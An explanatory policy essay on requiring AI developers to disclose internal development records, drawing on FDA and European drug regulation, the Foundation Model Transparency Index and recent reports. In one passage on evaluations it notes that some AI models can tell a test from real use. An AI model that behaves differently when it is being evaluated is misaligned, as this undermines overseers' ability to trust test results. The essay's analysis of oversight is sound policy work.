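# Mandatory disclosure of internal development records as a regulatory tool for AI systems

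## What are development records, and why make companies disclose them?

Mandatory disclosure of development records means that the law requires a company to hand over documents about how it made and tested a product. A development record is any document or data file the company makes while designing, building, testing or using that product, such as a table of test results or an engineer's memo about a fault. Brochures and press releases are not included, because the company writes them for the public.

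Drug regulation is the fullest example of mandatory disclosure of development records. Drug developers in the United States must submit large quantities of internal documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which adapts material from them for the public, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). People have proposed regulating AI in a similar way since at least 2017, when the lawyer Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms", and the idea returns whenever public attention to AI surges.

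### The maker knows more than anyone else

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a transaction knows much more than the other. A company that has spent years testing a product knows where it fails. Buyers know only what they learn from advertising and their own experience, and a regulator who cannot demand documents knows little more. The company also has a financial reason to publicize good results and withhold bad ones.

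*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, recounts two cases in which companies' public statements conflicted with their own research. Cigarette manufacturers' research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the matter was. The evidence became public only through litigation, which ended in a settlement in 1998. At ExxonMobil, researchers modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues chose these cases as warnings, so the cases can't show how common such misconduct is, but they do show that a company can hold strong evidence of harm for decades while the public argues over whether any exists. According to the report, developers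 of the most capable AI models are in a comparable position, since they know the most about what their models can do and what might go wrong.

Disclosure rules can also create new knowledge. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom the AI Now Institute cites, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This part of a regulator's job, called information production, involves getting knowledge about a product created, checked and shared. It matters for AI because even developers understand the inner workings of their models poorly, so some of the information a regulator wants is not yet in anyone's records.

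Critics object that disclosure can expose trade secrets (commercially valuable, confidential information that the law protects), reveal security weaknesses and slow development. In the United States, a duty to publish may also count as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Bommasani and colleagues reply that AI companies disclose so little now that they could disclose much more with very little burden, and that much of the information already exists inside the company. That last point is stronger when companies hand over existing files than when they have to write a polished submission.

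### How developers make an AI model

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such a model in stages.

The developer first gathers enormous quantities of data, such as text, images, audio or computer code, and then trains the model on it. The model is a network of simple connected units. Whenever it makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so that it does better. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", on specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure compute in arithmetical operations. A law can impose a duty that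 applies only above a certain amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. California and New York set theirs at 10^26 operations.

Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after the initial training run, to make it better at particular tasks and to shape its behaviour. During 2025, a growing share of the improvement in AI came from post-training and from giving models more compute while they worked on an answer. A regulator who asked only about the initial run would therefore miss much of what made a model capable.

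Developers then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation might measure how well the model writes software, and another whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Evaluation results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Some models can also tell a test from real use.

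Developers often release a model in stages. Google, for instance, may give it first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers, and then to a small share of users. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it afterwards. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release or without any release. Customers, journalists and independent researchers cannot observe it. OpenAI gave an example in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and that the company paused access. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI later restored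 limited access. The evidence came from the company's own monitoring, and no outsider could have collected it.

The public usually gets a system card, which is a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The developer publishes it with the model and decides what it includes.

### Four questions about any disclosure rule

Disclosure rules differ widely in what a company must disclose, to whom, when, and what happens if the disclosure is bad or missing. Bommasani and colleagues put the first two at the centre of AI transparency policy, but a rule that gets both right can still fail because the information comes too late or because withholding it has no consequences.

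A company can disclose raw records, a dossier or a summary. A dossier is an organised set of records and analyses about one product. A summary is the company's own short account, given instead of the records. Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests. With the raw records, a reader could find out which requests the testers tried, how often they ran the test, and whether the model did worse in an earlier run. But a regulator with a small staff may have more files than it can review. A dossier eases that problem, though it gives the company some control over what to include and how to present it.

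Companies can disclose development records to a regulator, a group of vetted outsiders or the public. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards public disclosure for many purposes, arguing that journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm, while governments are short of resources. They make an exception for specific vulnerabilities, which they say should be disclosed first to the people who can fix them. A rule can also require companies to give the regulator the full records and everyone else an edited version.

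A company may have to disclose records before training, before release, at regular intervals, after an incident or whenever the regulator asks. Before training, it has little to show except plans. Disclosure before release gives others a chance to object, but a rule that takes effect only at release doesn't cover a company's internal use of a system before then. Incident reports provide evidence about real use that tests don't, but only if people file them. One way to encourage people to report is to keep reports confidential, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System does, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator.

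A bad or missing disclosure can lead to embarrassment, a fine, a lawsuit or a ban on selling the product. The size of the penalty matters, because fines for large technology firms often amount to "a budget line", in the words of the AI Now Institute, and the firms can plan for them.

### Voluntary reports, audits and approval

People often confuse mandatory disclosure with three related practices, the closest of which is voluntary reporting. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. Unlike the legal document, the voluntary one does not depend on compute thresholds, and it may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI describes some practices in the voluntary framework as going beyond what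 the law requires, so a mandate can be narrower than good practice. But a company can rewrite a voluntary document whenever it likes. Both documents are descriptions for outside readers, and neither gives anyone access to the development records themselves.

In an outside audit, someone other than the developer tests the product or inspects the company. Unlike disclosure alone, an audit can find what the developer does not know. Bommasani and colleagues add that independent evaluators are far more numerous and varied than any company's own team, and have no contract with the developer to protect. Contractors paid by the developer lack that independence. Many developers' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, so researchers who do it risk a ban or legal action. Audits and disclosure are also each incomplete without the other, because an auditor who can only query the finished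 model will never see a test that the company ran and dropped, and a regulator who receives a file needs some way to check it.

Approval is a stronger power because the regulator can keep a product off the market until the evidence satisfies it. US rules for medical devices range from no review to full approval. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), a chapter from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that most devices in the lowest risk class skip review before sale. Most in the middle class need a "premarket notification", which the FDA reviews, and most in the highest class need FDA approval. The AI Now Institute attributes much of the FDA's strength to its control of entry to the market and finds no equivalent control for AI. It still expects documentation duties alone to change AI companies, because staff who must keep records think harder about what they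 are doing and enforcement agencies can use the records later. This prediction relies on an analogy with drugs, where documentation duties and approval have worked together.

### What outsiders learn without a mandate

The best measure of what AI companies disclose, largely voluntarily, is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that began in 2023 (a "foundation model" is a general-purpose AI model). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Seven companies reported on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two team members scored every item independently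 and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

A company earns a point by making the information public. On some indicators, it can also earn one by admitting that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. The Index measures openness, so a careless developer that published everything would score well.

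The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the Index, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. Some of the drop since 2024 comes from changes to the Index. The team wrote 55 new indicators, made several old ones stricter and kept only nine unchanged, and it scored four companies for the first time. Reports that the researchers compiled themselves also scored about half as high as reports that companies wrote.

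Still, scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years, and some reversals had nothing to do with the new indicators. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute supplier and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed this information a year later. The share of companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Transparency seems to have declined, though the 17-point drop in scores probably exaggerates by how much.

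The topics companies left out are more informative than their average score. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues offer the obvious explanation that capability results help sell the product and risk results invite lawsuits. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Many model cards and technical reports omitted even basic facts such as the model's size.

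Companies are this secretive partly by choice. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one cares about transparency, and IBM earned all 34 points for data, compute and other inputs. But IBM is an imperfect example for the rest, because it sells to businesses that want such assurances and it put the cost of its model at about $10 million. The models that use the most compute, by outside estimates, come from the developers that disclose the least about it.

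Those developers give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that compute figures, combined with details of a model's design and data, could let competitors reconstruct its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. These arguments against publication are much weaker against giving the same figures to a government in confidence. Bommasani and colleagues see little risk in that, as long as the government can keep the files secure.

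## What must drug companies submit, and how is it checked?

The FDA gained the power to demand drug companies' internal files in stages, mostly after a drug had killed or injured people.

### How scandals gave the FDA its powers

Around 1900, American companies could sell almost any mixture as medicine. Journalists exposed dangerous ingredients in popular remedies, and Congress responded with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required companies to state on the label if a drug departed from its standard form. The AI Now Institute explains that the act gave the government power over what companies claimed about their drugs, but that this was not enough to protect the public. Companies still did not have to test their drugs before selling them.

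In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide as a sweet-tasting liquid. The company had dissolved the drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze without checking whether the mixture was poisonous. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA. No law required a safety test, so the government's case against the company rested on the word "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol when it did not. A bill to overhaul the 1906 act had been stalled in Congress since 1933. After the deaths Congress passed a revised version, and from 1938 a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Reformers had also wanted the agency to have a clearer right to inspect factories, according to *Part II* of the FDA's online history.

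A weakness of the 1938 act was that an application took effect automatically after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which no study in the application would have revealed. Kelsey protected patients by noticing that evidence was missing, which worked only because the company could not sell the drug while its application was incomplete.

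In 1962, Congress amended the law to require companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The amendments also tightened control over human trials, because Richardson-Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug.

### Permission to test a drug on people

Before testing a new drug on people, a company must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the FDA. According to FDA guidance, the main parts include a general research plan, a brochure for the doctors who will run the trials, a protocol for each study, manufacturing information, and the results of laboratory and animal tests. The trial can begin after 30 days if the FDA raises no objection. If the agency considers the risk unreasonable, it can block the trial with an order called a clinical hold.

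Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the official collection of US federal rules, the research plan and the protocols are the central focus of this first file. According to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the company can limit the file to the research it will start when the 30 days end. It then submits new protocols as the research advances and annual reports on every study, so the agency follows the drug for years before anyone asks to sell it.

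A protocol states who can join a trial, what treatment each group gets, what the doctors will measure and how the company will analyse the results. The company commits to all this before it has any results. Suppose the main outcome in the protocol for the blood-pressure pill is the average reading after 12 weeks. If the pill fails at 12 weeks but looks good at eight, the company may be tempted to present the eight-week figure as the main finding. FDA reviewers would see the switch because they have the original protocol. A company can amend a protocol, but it normally has to send the FDA the new version before using it, and the agency keeps both.

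Testing in people usually goes through three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in perhaps 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to identify side effects and a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and the company gets its first real evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 trials enrol several hundred to several thousand patients to measure benefits and harms more precisely. If a potentially serious risk emerges at any point, federal rules, published online in the eCFR, require the company to notify both the FDA and every doctor testing the drug. The company also has to list its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them, which makes it harder to dismiss a series of injuries as coincidence.

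### The application to sell the drug

If the trials go well, the company files a new drug application (NDA), on which the FDA bases its decision. The rule on its contents, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, requires reports of every investigation of the drug that the company sponsored, plus any other relevant information it has obtained from any source. That includes foreign studies, unpublished papers and studies of uses the company isn't seeking approval for. If the company abandoned a controlled trial, it still has to submit the protocol and briefly describe the results.

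This is a much wider duty than supplying evidence for a claim. A company that could choose which studies to submit might run five trials and send in only the two that succeeded. The FDA would then have two accurate reports but a badly mistaken idea of the drug. Requiring every study prevents this only if the agency can find out which studies exist. The IND helps because the company had to file a protocol for each trial before it began. Trials run entirely abroad may never have had an IND, so the agency has less to compare the company's list with.

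Along with the records, the application includes a summary written at roughly the level of detail of a scientific journal article. A reviewer who doubts a sentence in the summary can use an index to find the volume and page with the supporting data.

The most detailed part of the dossier is the patient-level data, which gives the results for each person rather than group averages. eCFR requires tables of each patient's data for the main phase 2 and phase 3 trials and the earliest phase 1 studies. For other clinical studies, it requires only tables of the safety data. The company may leave out tables that are irrelevant to safety or effectiveness if the FDA agrees in advance.

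For some patients, the company must also submit the case report form, where the trial's doctors recorded what happened to that person. The rule covers everyone who died during a study or dropped out because of a medical problem, including patients who took a placebo, whether or not anyone blamed the drug. Even if a company sincerely believes that a patient's fatal heart attack had nothing to do with its drug, the FDA receives the form and can judge for itself. It can also compare the heart attacks in the drug and placebo groups.

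The animal studies cover poisoning from single and repeated doses, cancer, and effects on reproduction and the developing fetus, which were the gap in the thalidomide application. They also track how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug.

The manufacturing section describes the ingredients, the method of synthesis, the equipment and the quality tests. The company must supply production records, which log how workers made each lot, for certain batches, including those it used to test the drug's shelf life. It must also name every outside contractor that made, packaged or tested the drug. The FDA can ask for samples of the drug. The company usually sends them to at least two of the agency's laboratories, in quantities large enough to run every test in the application three times. The laboratories check both the drug and the company's test methods.

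During the review, the company has to add new safety findings to the file, and the FDA can request more patient data. If the company takes more than 30 days to answer, the agency may extend the review. Delay costs the company sales, so it has a strong reason to reply quickly.

### Safety reports after approval

Even a large phase 3 trial will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000. After approval, many more people take the drug, including some who were too old or too ill to join a trial. The company must therefore keep reporting side effects. The deadlines below come from the federal rules on trials and applications and from eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*.

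| Stage | What the company reports to the FDA | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Human trials | Potential serious risks, such as a serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 calendar days after the company decides that the information qualifies |
| Human trials | An unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 calendar days |
| Review of the marketing application | New safety information | 4 months after submission, with any resubmission, and whenever the FDA asks |
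| After approval | Each serious and unexpected adverse event | 15 calendar days after the company first hears of it |
| After approval | New information about such an event | 15 calendar days |
| First 3 years after approval | Other adverse events from ordinary use in the United States | Every quarter, within 30 days of its end |
| Later years | The same | Every year, within 60 days of the approval anniversary |

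A serious event causes, for example, death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. An unexpected event is one that the drug's label doesn't list, or that is worse or more specific than what the label lists. If a label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of a patient's liver tissue is an unexpected event. These definitions leave the company less room to decide that a case isn't worth reporting.

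When a drug is in ordinary use, the reporting duty applies whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused the event. eCFR also states that a report is not an admission that the drug did harm, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to advise against reporting. Companies have more discretion in studies they run after approval, where they must file a 15-day report only if they conclude that the drug may reasonably have caused the event.

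Each adverse event report includes details such as the patient's age, the dose, whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and the lot number. With the lot number, investigators can trace a cluster of injuries to a single faulty batch. The company must keep its adverse event records, including raw data and letters, for ten years. If it doesn't keep the records or make the reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval and end sales.

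The main weakness of this system is that companies don't hear about many side effects. Doctors and patients in the United States mostly report them voluntarily, and many never do. A company can therefore meet every deadline in the table and still have a very incomplete record of the harm its drug does.

### Why the FDA can check the records

A drug company that invents numbers for its dossier risks being caught, because a trial leaves many records of the same event, made by different people. When a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure, the reading goes into the clinic's chart. Someone copies it onto the case report form, and the company enters it in a table and includes it in an average in the study report. An inspector can trace that average back to the chart.

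This works only if people make the original records properly and keep them, so federal rules cover that too. Laboratories that run animal safety studies must follow "good laboratory practice", which requires staff to record observations promptly and to sign and date them. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason. A quality assurance unit separate from the study's staff monitors the work. The company's marketing application must state whether each of these studies followed the rules and, if one did not, explain why.

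Doctors who run trials must keep a case history for each participant, including medical records and signed consent forms. Factories must record who performed and checked each significant step in making each batch, and their quality laboratories must keep complete data from all tests, including those the drug failed.

Most of these duties apply years before the company submits its marketing application. Without similar duties, a law for AI or any other industry that ordered companies to hand over their existing files would give the regulator records that staff had no duty to make carefully, and companies could legally have deleted the unfavorable ones.

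FDA inspectors visit laboratories, trial sites and factories to compare the submitted data with the originals. The application helps them prepare. It includes a separate copy of the manufacturing section, sent to the FDA's local office and certified as identical to the reviewers' copy, so that inspectors can compare the factory with the company's description of it. It also lists the trials in which the company itself checked patients' original records. After approval, inspectors look at how companies handle reports of side effects. Older FDA instructions required inspectors who found serious deficiencies to copy the company's written procedures and establish whether it had enough qualified staff. A company that refuses an inspection breaks the law and gives the FDA grounds to reject its application.

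Inspectors can visit only a small share of trial sites, so they have to choose them well. Patient-level data help them choose, because data from invented patients tend to show unusual patterns, such as readings that vary too little or end in the same digit too often.

FDA statisticians also use the data to rerun the company's main calculations and try different ones. Suppose 60 people stopped taking the blood-pressure pill early and the company left them out of its analysis. If many of them stopped because the pill was not working, the average for the rest would make the pill look better than it is. A statistician can put the 60 back in, try several assumptions about how they would have done, and check whether the pill still shows a benefit. Re-analysis is good at exposing a fragile or flattering choice of method, but it is much less reliable at detecting careful forgery, because false data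 can produce consistent results. To catch forgery, the agency depends on inspections and on insiders who speak up.

The penalties for lying can be severe. The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval if an application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. It can also stop reviewing a company's other applications until the company shows that its data are reliable. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The FDA can also bar people convicted of certain drug-related crimes from working for drug companies. The threat of punishment still did not stop Ranbaxy, a generic drug maker, from getting false data past the agency for years.

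### European regulators rely more on company reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many new drugs for the European Union, has instead assessed clinical evidence mainly from summaries and clinical study reports, as it stated when it began a pilot of another approach (EMA, 2022). A clinical study report is the company's full account of one trial and can run to thousands of pages. It gives European reviewers far more detail than a journal article would, but they are still reading the company's own analysis.

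European regulators get some data on individual patients. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* explains that companies have submitted it as listings in PDF files, which are hard to analyse. A reviewer can look up one patient in such a file, but can't easily recalculate the result of a trial with 3,000. Busa, writing for PHUSE, an association of clinical data specialists, contrasts this with the United States, Japan and China, whose agencies all require clinical study data. EMA's interim report on its pilot points out that European regulators can already request the data, so the difference is more in routine than in legal power.

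That trial, a pilot that started in 2022, lets companies volunteer patient-level data in a form that software can analyse. Regulators use the data to examine benefits and harms, study how the body handles a drug and choose which trial sites to inspect. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) reports that the pilot had covered ten applications by June 2025, and that early results matched the agency's hopes that the data would help it understand trials better, ask companies fewer questions and use inspections more efficiently. By December 2025 the pilot had covered 13 applications, and EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) reported early evidence that the data could speed up approvals. The pilot is decent evidence that the data are useful to reviewers, but it can't show how often they would expose a misleading application, because 13 cases are not many and a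 company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

The contrast with the FDA still holds at the end of 2026, though probably not for much longer. The European Commission proposed that companies routinely submit patient-level data with their first application to sell a drug. The European Parliament gave final approval to the wider reform on 25 November 2026. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the new laws enter into force on 23 December and that most provisions apply from December 2028. European regulators have planned accordingly, and the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026) schedules a move from the pilot to systematic submission over those three years for drugs that go through the EU's central procedure.

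European regulators will not re-analyse every trial for which they get data. Psarelli expects the depth of analysis to vary, with statistical work for selected cases such as complex dossiers or companies that do not cooperate. A parallel pilot with data from animal studies gives some idea of the workload. By December 2025, EMA had received such data with 27 applications to sell a drug, and regulators had analysed the data for 15 of them.

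## How does a drug agency turn company files into public knowledge?

The public never sees most of the files that drug companies send to the FDA, but the agency still adds to public knowledge by publishing some of what it learns and by making companies run trials they would otherwise have skipped. Eisenberg (2007), in *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy*, argued that some of the agency's powers make more sense as ways to get information about drugs than as ways to keep unsafe products off the market. Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, built on that idea to explain how information is produced.

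### Why companies run trials they would rather skip

A large trial costs millions of dollars, and once the result is public anyone can use it for free, so companies have less reason to fund one. Patents partly solve this problem. A company with a patent gains from a study that shows its drug works, because nobody else can sell the drug, but it loses sales if a study shows the drug damages the heart. Rivals might pay for that second study, but it would help every other competitor just as much, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Kapczynski concludes that an unregulated market would produce too little evidence about drugs, and that the evidence would be skewed towards positive results.

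Her main example is Merck's painkiller Vioxx. The company's scientists worried early on that the drug might harm the heart, yet none of the studies it ran for FDA approval was designed to measure that risk. Clear evidence came later, when Merck had to run new trials to seek approval for another use. The case supports the theory but also counts against the FDA, which had approved the drug without a study of its most serious danger.

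The agency gets its leverage from its control over marketing. Suppose doctors notice that a blood-pressure pill also seems to prevent migraines. They can prescribe it for migraines immediately, but the company can't promote that use until it has run trials and the FDA has accepted the results. Kapczynski, following Eisenberg, explains this restriction as a way to get the trials done, since the company has the expertise to run them and a patent that lets it recover the cost, while an individual doctor has neither. The restriction is harder to explain as patient protection, because a use too dangerous to advertise should also be too dangerous to prescribe.

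This leverage weakens once a drug is on sale. Kapczynski cites research on 22 drugs that the FDA approved through a fast track between 2009 and 2013, often on preliminary evidence. Companies had completed only half of the required follow-up studies within three years. The sample is small, and trials also run late for innocent reasons, but the delays are consistent with weaker leverage after approval. The courts may weaken it further. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the FDA from punishing a company for truthfully promoting an unapproved use. Kapczynski fears that companies will seek approval for the narrowest possible use and then promote other uses without proper trials.

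Someone also has to check the results. The legal scholar Richard Epstein has proposed that the FDA should lose its power to ban drugs and should compete with private organisations that would certify them. Kapczynski replies that private certifiers would have neither the data nor the money. Companies leave about half of completed trials unpublished, and only the FDA has a right to see everything. Checking it all is expensive. One company's application for a single use of a drug filled 417,000 pages, and the FDA office that reviews new drugs had more than 1,000 staff. Insurers could afford some of this work, but they would concentrate on expensive drugs and would have a reason to find fault with those drugs.

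Checking trial records can be laborious. After safety concerns emerged about the diabetes drug Avandia, FDA staff went through adverse event forms by hand, collected more data on hundreds of trial participants and found several deaths that the trial's records had missed. A few missed deaths in a trial can correspond to hundreds among the people who later take the drug.

Syed extends the theory in the *Yale Law Journal* by treating a chemical compound and the knowledge that it is safe and effective as two separate products. He argues that the knowledge drives the economics of the drug industry. If he is right, a regulator that demands evidence helps create much of what makes a drug valuable.

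### What the FDA publishes about approved drugs

A drug's label is its official description for doctors. The company drafts it and the FDA has to approve it. It covers the approved uses, doses, warnings and known side effects, with a short account of the main trials. Labels usually leave out trials that failed, so a doctor may learn that a drug beat a placebo in two trials but not that it failed to do so in three others.

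The FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists write reviews explaining how they assessed the evidence for a drug, including unsuccessful trials. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the agency to post these reviews within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. It also requires a summary of any disagreements among the reviewers or with the company. Researchers have used the reviews to show that medical journals made antidepressants look more effective than they were. But a review is the FDA's edited account of the data, and readers can't redo its calculations without the patient records.

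For some difficult decisions, the FDA asks an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency and the company each publish a briefing paper before the meeting, so outsiders can compare two interpretations of the same trials before the FDA decides. The FDA took its new analysis of Avandia to such a meeting in 2013. However, the agency chooses which drugs get a meeting, and many don't get one.

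The 2007 law also expanded a public registry of clinical trials. The organisation responsible for a trial must generally register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must post the results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, although a company still seeking approval can delay this. Registration lets outsiders, as well as FDA reviewers, notice if researchers later switch their main outcome. Phase 1 trials are exempt. The posted results are totals and averages for each group of patients.

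Trial registries also suffer from poor compliance. Morten and Kapczynski (2021), in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, cite an investigation by the journalist Charles Piller, who found that many American universities and federal laboratories had not published results from trials they sponsored. Even full compliance would leave the FDA's own files closed, as *Access to Pharmaceutical Data at the FDA*, an article in *Law and Contemporary Problems*, argues against people who considered a registry a complete solution.

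Anyone can also search the FDA's database of adverse event reports, which come from companies, doctors and patients. These reports describe suspected side effects, and often nobody has established that the drug caused the problem. Two people may also report the same case. The database doesn't show how many people took each drug, so if one drug has 500 reports and another has 50, the first may have ten times as many users. The reports are useful for noticing a possible danger, but confirming it takes a proper study.

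### The dispute over rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it explains why to the company in a "complete response letter". Other companies could learn from these letters which trial designs the agency finds inadequate. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, quotes a scholar who regards failures as "first and foremost, sources of knowledge". But the FDA long kept the letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so patients and investors had to rely on the company's announcement.

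Those announcements were incomplete. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The companies had mentioned 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, according to Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. That count treats trivial and fatal defects equally, but FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) reports that companies also left out 85% of the concerns about safety and effectiveness, so the omissions were not limited to technicalities.

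In 2010, an FDA task force recommended publishing the letters, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported the idea and then dropped it. He said afterwards that the FDA lacked the staff to remove confidential passages from so many letters, and that industry objections had not been the problem.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, formally called complete response letters. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned drugs the agency had later approved, and that most were already public in the approval files. In September the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly. Heavy redaction made many of the letters hard to use, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another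 Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*.

The FDA's policy of publishing its rejection letters may have made companies more open, since a company that expects its letter to come out anyway has little to gain from a selective press release. When the FDA rejected a drug from the biotech company Disc in February 2026, Disc published the letter with its own announcement. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* contrasts this with how such companies usually behaved before.

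In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking it to involve companies more in publishing the letters and to remove all confidential information. The agency paused publication. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that the industry lawyer Eva Temkin argued in June that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the FDA's own regulations. The FDA resumed publication on 10 July with a new batch of letters. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported 14 letters, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) reported 16.

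On 2 October the FDA said it was committed to being as forthcoming as possible about its decisions. Six weeks later, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing the letters again. Before leaving office, Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed the policy, had asked Congress to authorise it explicitly. According to RAPS, the agency had also planned to propose a rule in October that would give the commissioner wider discretion to release letters. Such a rule would make publication easier to defend in court, but it would also leave the commissioner free to stop publishing.

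### Europe and Canada publish companies' trial reports

The European Medicines Agency routinely explains its refusals. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a drug safety newsletter, the agency publishes questions and answers about a refusal on the Friday after the meeting that produced it, and the full documentation two weeks after the European Commission's final decision. The agency follows the same schedule for approvals.

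EMA also publishes the companies' clinical study reports, including those for drugs it refused and for applications the companies withdrew. It began doing this in 2016. The company proposes redactions and the agency decides whether to accept them. Health Canada began publishing similar reports in 2019. Canadian regulations end the confidentiality of most clinical information once Health Canada makes its final decision, and people can also request reports on older drugs.

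An outside researcher can use a clinical study report to compare a trial's plan with what the company did and to find results that never appeared in a journal. Neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) routinely publishes the patient-level data needed to recalculate those results. The FDA receives more data than EMA and checks it more thoroughly, but EMA publishes more of what the company wrote. A regulator can therefore be good at either checking records or sharing them without being good at both.

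American researchers can read foreign regulators' reports on drugs sold in several countries, but Morten and Kapczynski count reliance on those regulators among the inadequate substitutes for disclosure by the FDA. One risk is that a foreign regulator stops publishing. EMA suspended publication for most drugs in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and began to resume only in 2023.

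### What stays secret in the United States

The FDA does not routinely release trial protocols, clinical study reports or data on individual patients. Researchers can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but Kapczynski reports that the agency has released most such data only after long litigation, and has kept some of it secret even then. Companies object that disclosure would reveal confidential business information and endanger patients' privacy.

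Manufacturing information is the hardest to get because trade secret law protects much of it. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, describes researchers who wanted to try an old HIV drug against leukemia. The FDA released 464 pages on the drug's safety and pharmacology but removed everything about how to make it, even though the maker had publicly abandoned the drug and more than 20 years had passed since the trials.

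Morten and Kapczynski want the FDA to publish safety and effectiveness data without waiting for requests. Under their plan, the agency would release the data on every newly approved drug and open older files for a limited number of especially important drugs. Each company would submit a second copy of its clinical data, already redacted for publication. This would move much of the redaction work from the agency to the company and ease the staffing problem that Gottlieb described. The FDA would still have to check that companies did not remove too much.

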